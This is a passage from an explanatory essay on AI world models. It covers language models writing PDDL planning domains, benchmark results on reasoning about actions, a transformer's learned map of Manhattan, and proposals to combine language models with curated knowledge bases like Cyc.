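Here "conn" means the two places are connected. Suppose the language model leaves out the condition that the destination is open. The file is still valid PDDL, so the checker accepts it, and the planner will send the robot through locked doors, as STRIPS would have done.

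An omitted effect can instead block actions the robot should be able to take. The grid domain has separate properties for a place being locked and being open. A longer description of the domain in *Text2World* includes that a place is no longer locked after the robot unlocks it, but omits that the place is then open. If a language model wrote only the effect in that description, the robot could unlock a place but not enter it.

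These omissions are the qualification and ramification problems in a new form. The language model now has to supply the conditions and indirect effects that the person didn't mention.

### How well language models wrote the files

Hu and colleagues collected 1,801 PDDL files from public sources and planning competitions and reduced them to 103 good domains. Six computer science graduates wrote English descriptions that deliberately left out preconditions and effects. Two domains served as examples, and the other 101 made up the test set.

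They scored each file by whether standard software accepted it and by how well its preconditions and effects matched the original's. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's statements that are correct with the share of the original's statements that the model wrote. For instance, if the original has three preconditions and the model writes two of them and nothing else, the F1 score is 80 percent.

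| Model, early 2025 test | Files accepted at first | Files accepted after up to three repairs | Preconditions (F1) after repairs | Effects (F1) after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 54.5% | 84.2% | 50.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 75.2% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.4% | 79.2% | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 89.1% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
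| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown two examples | 78.2% | 88.1% | 71.3% | 73.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 did best without examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with two finished domains as examples, which suggests that many of its failures without them came from the notation.

The repairs improved the syntax much more than the content. If rejected files count as zero in the F1 scores, as they seem to, the files that DeepSeek-R1 got accepted at the first attempt averaged about 80 percent on preconditions, while those that needed repair averaged about 44 percent. This is as expected, because the checker reports syntax errors and cannot detect whether a file describes doors correctly.

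Hu and colleagues also examined the errors Claude 3.5 Sonnet made when given the two examples. Of its 101 files, 24 were correct, 12 were invalid and 65 had errors of meaning. The team classified 91 errors of meaning, of which 27 were missing or wrong preconditions, 26 were missing or wrong effects, 16 were unnecessary conditions or effects, and 13 contradicted the description. The other nine were harmless differences in wording, so the count of 24 correct files may be a little low.

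Although the average F1 score was over 70 percent, fewer than a quarter of the files were entirely correct. Many plans might still work, because they may never use the faulty action. But a planner searches for any sequence of actions that its rules allow, so a missing condition can allow a shortcut that doesn't exist in the real domain, and the planner may well use it.

A better checker would look for errors of meaning. Hu and colleagues tried using a language model for this, but it correctly judged whether a file contained such errors only 55 percent of the time. Its agreement with human judges was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Running the plans in a simulator would catch some errors, but this would require an accurate simulator of the domain, which is itself a world model.

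All these language models were released in 2024 or early 2025. Their successors are far more capable, so the error rates are probably out of date. The kinds of error are likely to last longer, because a short description still omits the same things. PDDL files are also common on the internet, so a language model may have seen some of the domains in training. Hu and colleagues tested for memorization by having GPT-4 continue each file from its opening words. The continuations overlapped with the originals much less than in earlier collections, but the test couldn't rule out memorization.

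The test also has a limit that better models won't remove, because it compares each file with one that a person wrote. A perfect score would mean only that the language model had thought of everything the human builder had. If the builder had forgotten that keys can break, a file that also omitted this would lose no marks, and one that included it could lose marks for adding an unnecessary condition.

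### Whether the bottleneck has gone

Encoding knowledge cost Project Halo's teams about $10,000 a page, and language models have made it cheaper. A language model can draft a small planning domain in minutes, and nobody has to teach a doctor or chemist to write logic.

When Hu and colleagues gave the models longer descriptions that spelled out preconditions and effects, the scores consistently improved. So the models were better at translating what they were told than at filling in what the descriptions left out. Human experts also had trouble filling in unstated details. When a language model writes the rules, somebody still has to run cases and look for wrong answers, as PUFF's engineers did.

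*Text2World* did not test upkeep, the other half of the bottleneck. A language model could presumably have saved Digital's staff a lot of typing on XCON, but it would have had to handle the hidden interactions between rules. A fair test would give a language model a large working knowledge base and a series of product changes, then count the orders that came out wrong after each change.

### Asking the language model directly

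A language model can also predict the results of actions directly, without writing a formal model. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ActionReasoningBench* on eight domains from planning competitions. They described each domain in English, gave a starting situation and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions, and asked language models what would then be true or possible.

In these tests, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 got an average of 73.6 percent of questions right when they had to track the properties of one object, and 65.6 percent when they had to describe the whole situation. They averaged 62.4 percent on the effects of an action and 58.7 percent on which actions were possible, which depends on preconditions. Questions with numerical answers, such as how many actions were possible, were the hardest, at 33.2 percent. Scores also fell as the action sequences grew longer.

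Handa and colleagues then added indirect effects. In the blocks domain, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Suppose block A is on block B, B is on the table, and the robot moves A to the table. The move directly changes only A's position, but it also makes B clear and both blocks stable. The test included chains of such effects up to four levels deep.

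On questions involving indirect effects, GPT-4o answered none correctly, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a model designed for reasoning, answered 18.4 percent correctly. Guessing would get about half of true-or-false questions right, so these questions presumably required complete lists of properties, where a single omission can make an answer wrong. The scores are therefore a harsh measure of how much the models worked out. Both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

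The models failed to apply the rules about clear and stable blocks even though the question stated them. Handa and colleagues produced the correct answers by converting the domains into answer set programming, a form of nonmonotonic logic, and running a solver. On problems like these, a symbolic program with the right rules makes no mistakes, however long the sequence of actions. The researchers didn't let the language models use such tools because they wanted to measure the models' own reasoning. Someone who wanted dependable answers would have the language model translate the rules and leave the inference to the solver, though the answers would then depend on the accuracy of the translation.

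### A learned map of Manhattan

Street navigation allows a rare fair comparison between learned and hand-built world models, which usually do different jobs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks learned to predict the next direction without being given a map.

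A hand-built model is easy to make here. It consists of 4,580 intersections and the 9,846 streets that connect them, and an ordinary search program can find a route from any point.

The learned models looked almost as good at first. They produced valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new pairs of starting points and destinations, and nearly every turn was legal. One network was trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points, and 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible.

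Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to explain why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. The board has 1,000 rows, and players keep dropping discs until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore forced the taxis to take detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal direction it rated lowest, always leaving a possible route to the destination. With no detours, the shortest-route network succeeded on 99 percent of trips. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, it succeeded on 66 percent, and with a 10 percent chance, on 6 percent.

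The drop at 1 percent means that the network must have failed on nearly every trip that included a detour. The training routes averaged about 40 turns, and only about a third of trips of that length would include one. The explicit map with a search program succeeds on every trip, because it works out a new route from wherever the taxi is. The network is brittle in the way Lenat described, even though nobody wrote any rules for it.

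Another network, trained on random routes through the streets, did far better and still got about half of trips right when the testers forced three-quarters of the turns. But the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

### Looking inside the network

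In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-wandering network and reached a different conclusion. They found a pattern of activity for almost every intersection. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's presence from these patterns at least 90 percent of the time.

A pattern that researchers can read might still play no part in the network's decisions. To test this, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. If the network used these patterns as a map, it would choose the turn that was right from the other intersection. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the trials. When they removed a separate signal they had found for the direction of the destination, the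 network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

This network had a fairly good map. The researchers could recover the correct next intersection from a place and a direction about 89 percent of the time, while an explicit list of streets would give it every time.

The network stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. Most of its illegal turns happened when the signal for the current intersection weakened and another took over, so the network chose a turn that was legal at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns, so confusing them often did no harm.

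The signal weakened most when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 percent of training positions met both conditions, compared with 5.4 percent in the test that produced Vafa and colleagues' map. Forced detours also put taxis in this situation. The failures therefore came mainly from conditions that training had hardly covered, much as an expert system fails on cases its builders didn't foresee.

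When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout the trip, the success rate with forced detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. That supports their explanation, but over a quarter of trips still failed, so a weak signal at the stage they corrected can't be the only cause.

Researchers have confirmed Vafa and colleagues' verdict on the network trained on shortest routes. It found such routes almost perfectly without anything like a complete map. The researchers could reliably read only 12.7 percent of its intersections, and it never succeeded in their own detour test. The choice of training routes mattered far more than the size of the network.

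Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, got better results from a network with as many layers as the earlier one but fewer parameters. They trained it to predict its own next internal state as well as the next direction. Beckmann and colleagues found that a network of this type succeeded on 78.5 percent of trips with forced detours, the best score in their comparison. Teoh and colleagues tested only trips that needed no more planning than those in training. This is a sensible way to measure the map by itself, but it leaves out some of the conditions in which the earlier network failed.

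If the city closes a street, an explicit map is wrong until somebody deletes the entry. But deleting it takes a moment and affects nothing else, whereas three researchers needed a detailed study to find out what the network's map contained.

### Proposals to combine the two

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus argued that trustworthy general AI would need both language models and inference engines with curated knowledge. They wrote that language models produce plausible text that may be wrong, while an inference engine with curated knowledge can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. They listed 16 things that trustworthy AI would need. Marcus has said that the paper grew out of a much longer joint manuscript, and that he helped polish it when Lenat realized he didn't have much time left. Marcus did not expect Cyc as it stood to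 replace language models, and he judged it neither a success nor a failure.

The results on indirect effects support part of this argument, since an inference engine reliably works out such effects and the language models of 2024 did so badly. The results on machine-written planning models show that the combination would still be weak where the language model omits a condition. If it leaves out the condition that a door must be open, the gap won't show up in the engine's record of its reasoning, just as the gap about the statue's shape wouldn't have shown up in Cyc's.

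*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees that language models remain brittle but points out that Cyc is proprietary and complex. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* also criticizes the lack of access to Cyc. It proposes modules of knowledge that engineers could install as easily as a Python library. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it holds, and could be expressed in logic, a causal model or even unambiguous English.

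The proposal also recommends judging such knowledge by whether adding it improves a system's performance on a set of tasks. Davis and the evaluators of Project Halo had wanted this kind of evidence about Cyc. The proposal mentions that language models might contribute basic knowledge about time, space and causes, but describes research on this as under-explored. It also reports that robot planners still need everyday knowledge that people build separately for each project, so by its account the bottleneck remained in 2025.

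Authors in 2026 give similar reasons for not relying on hand-written knowledge alone. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe symbolic AI as brittle when information is incomplete and too slow in open-ended settings. They offer this as background and don't test it. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, thinks that experts can build a symbolic system for a narrow, closed domain, but that hand-building one as broad as a language model is intractable. His only evidence is Cyc, which is limited support for so general a claim, though no other project has come as close to testing it.

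Yang would rather automatically align and merge the many symbolic systems that already exist. DARPA's contractors found this laborious on a smaller scale in the 1990s, and according to the 2025 proposal, there is still no easy way to translate between formalisms. Differences in meaning also make merging difficult. In one of the proposal's examples, a bottle contains wine and the wine contains alcohol. A program that merged two knowledge bases without distinguishing these senses of "contains" might conclude that somebody can pour out the alcohol and leave the wine behind.
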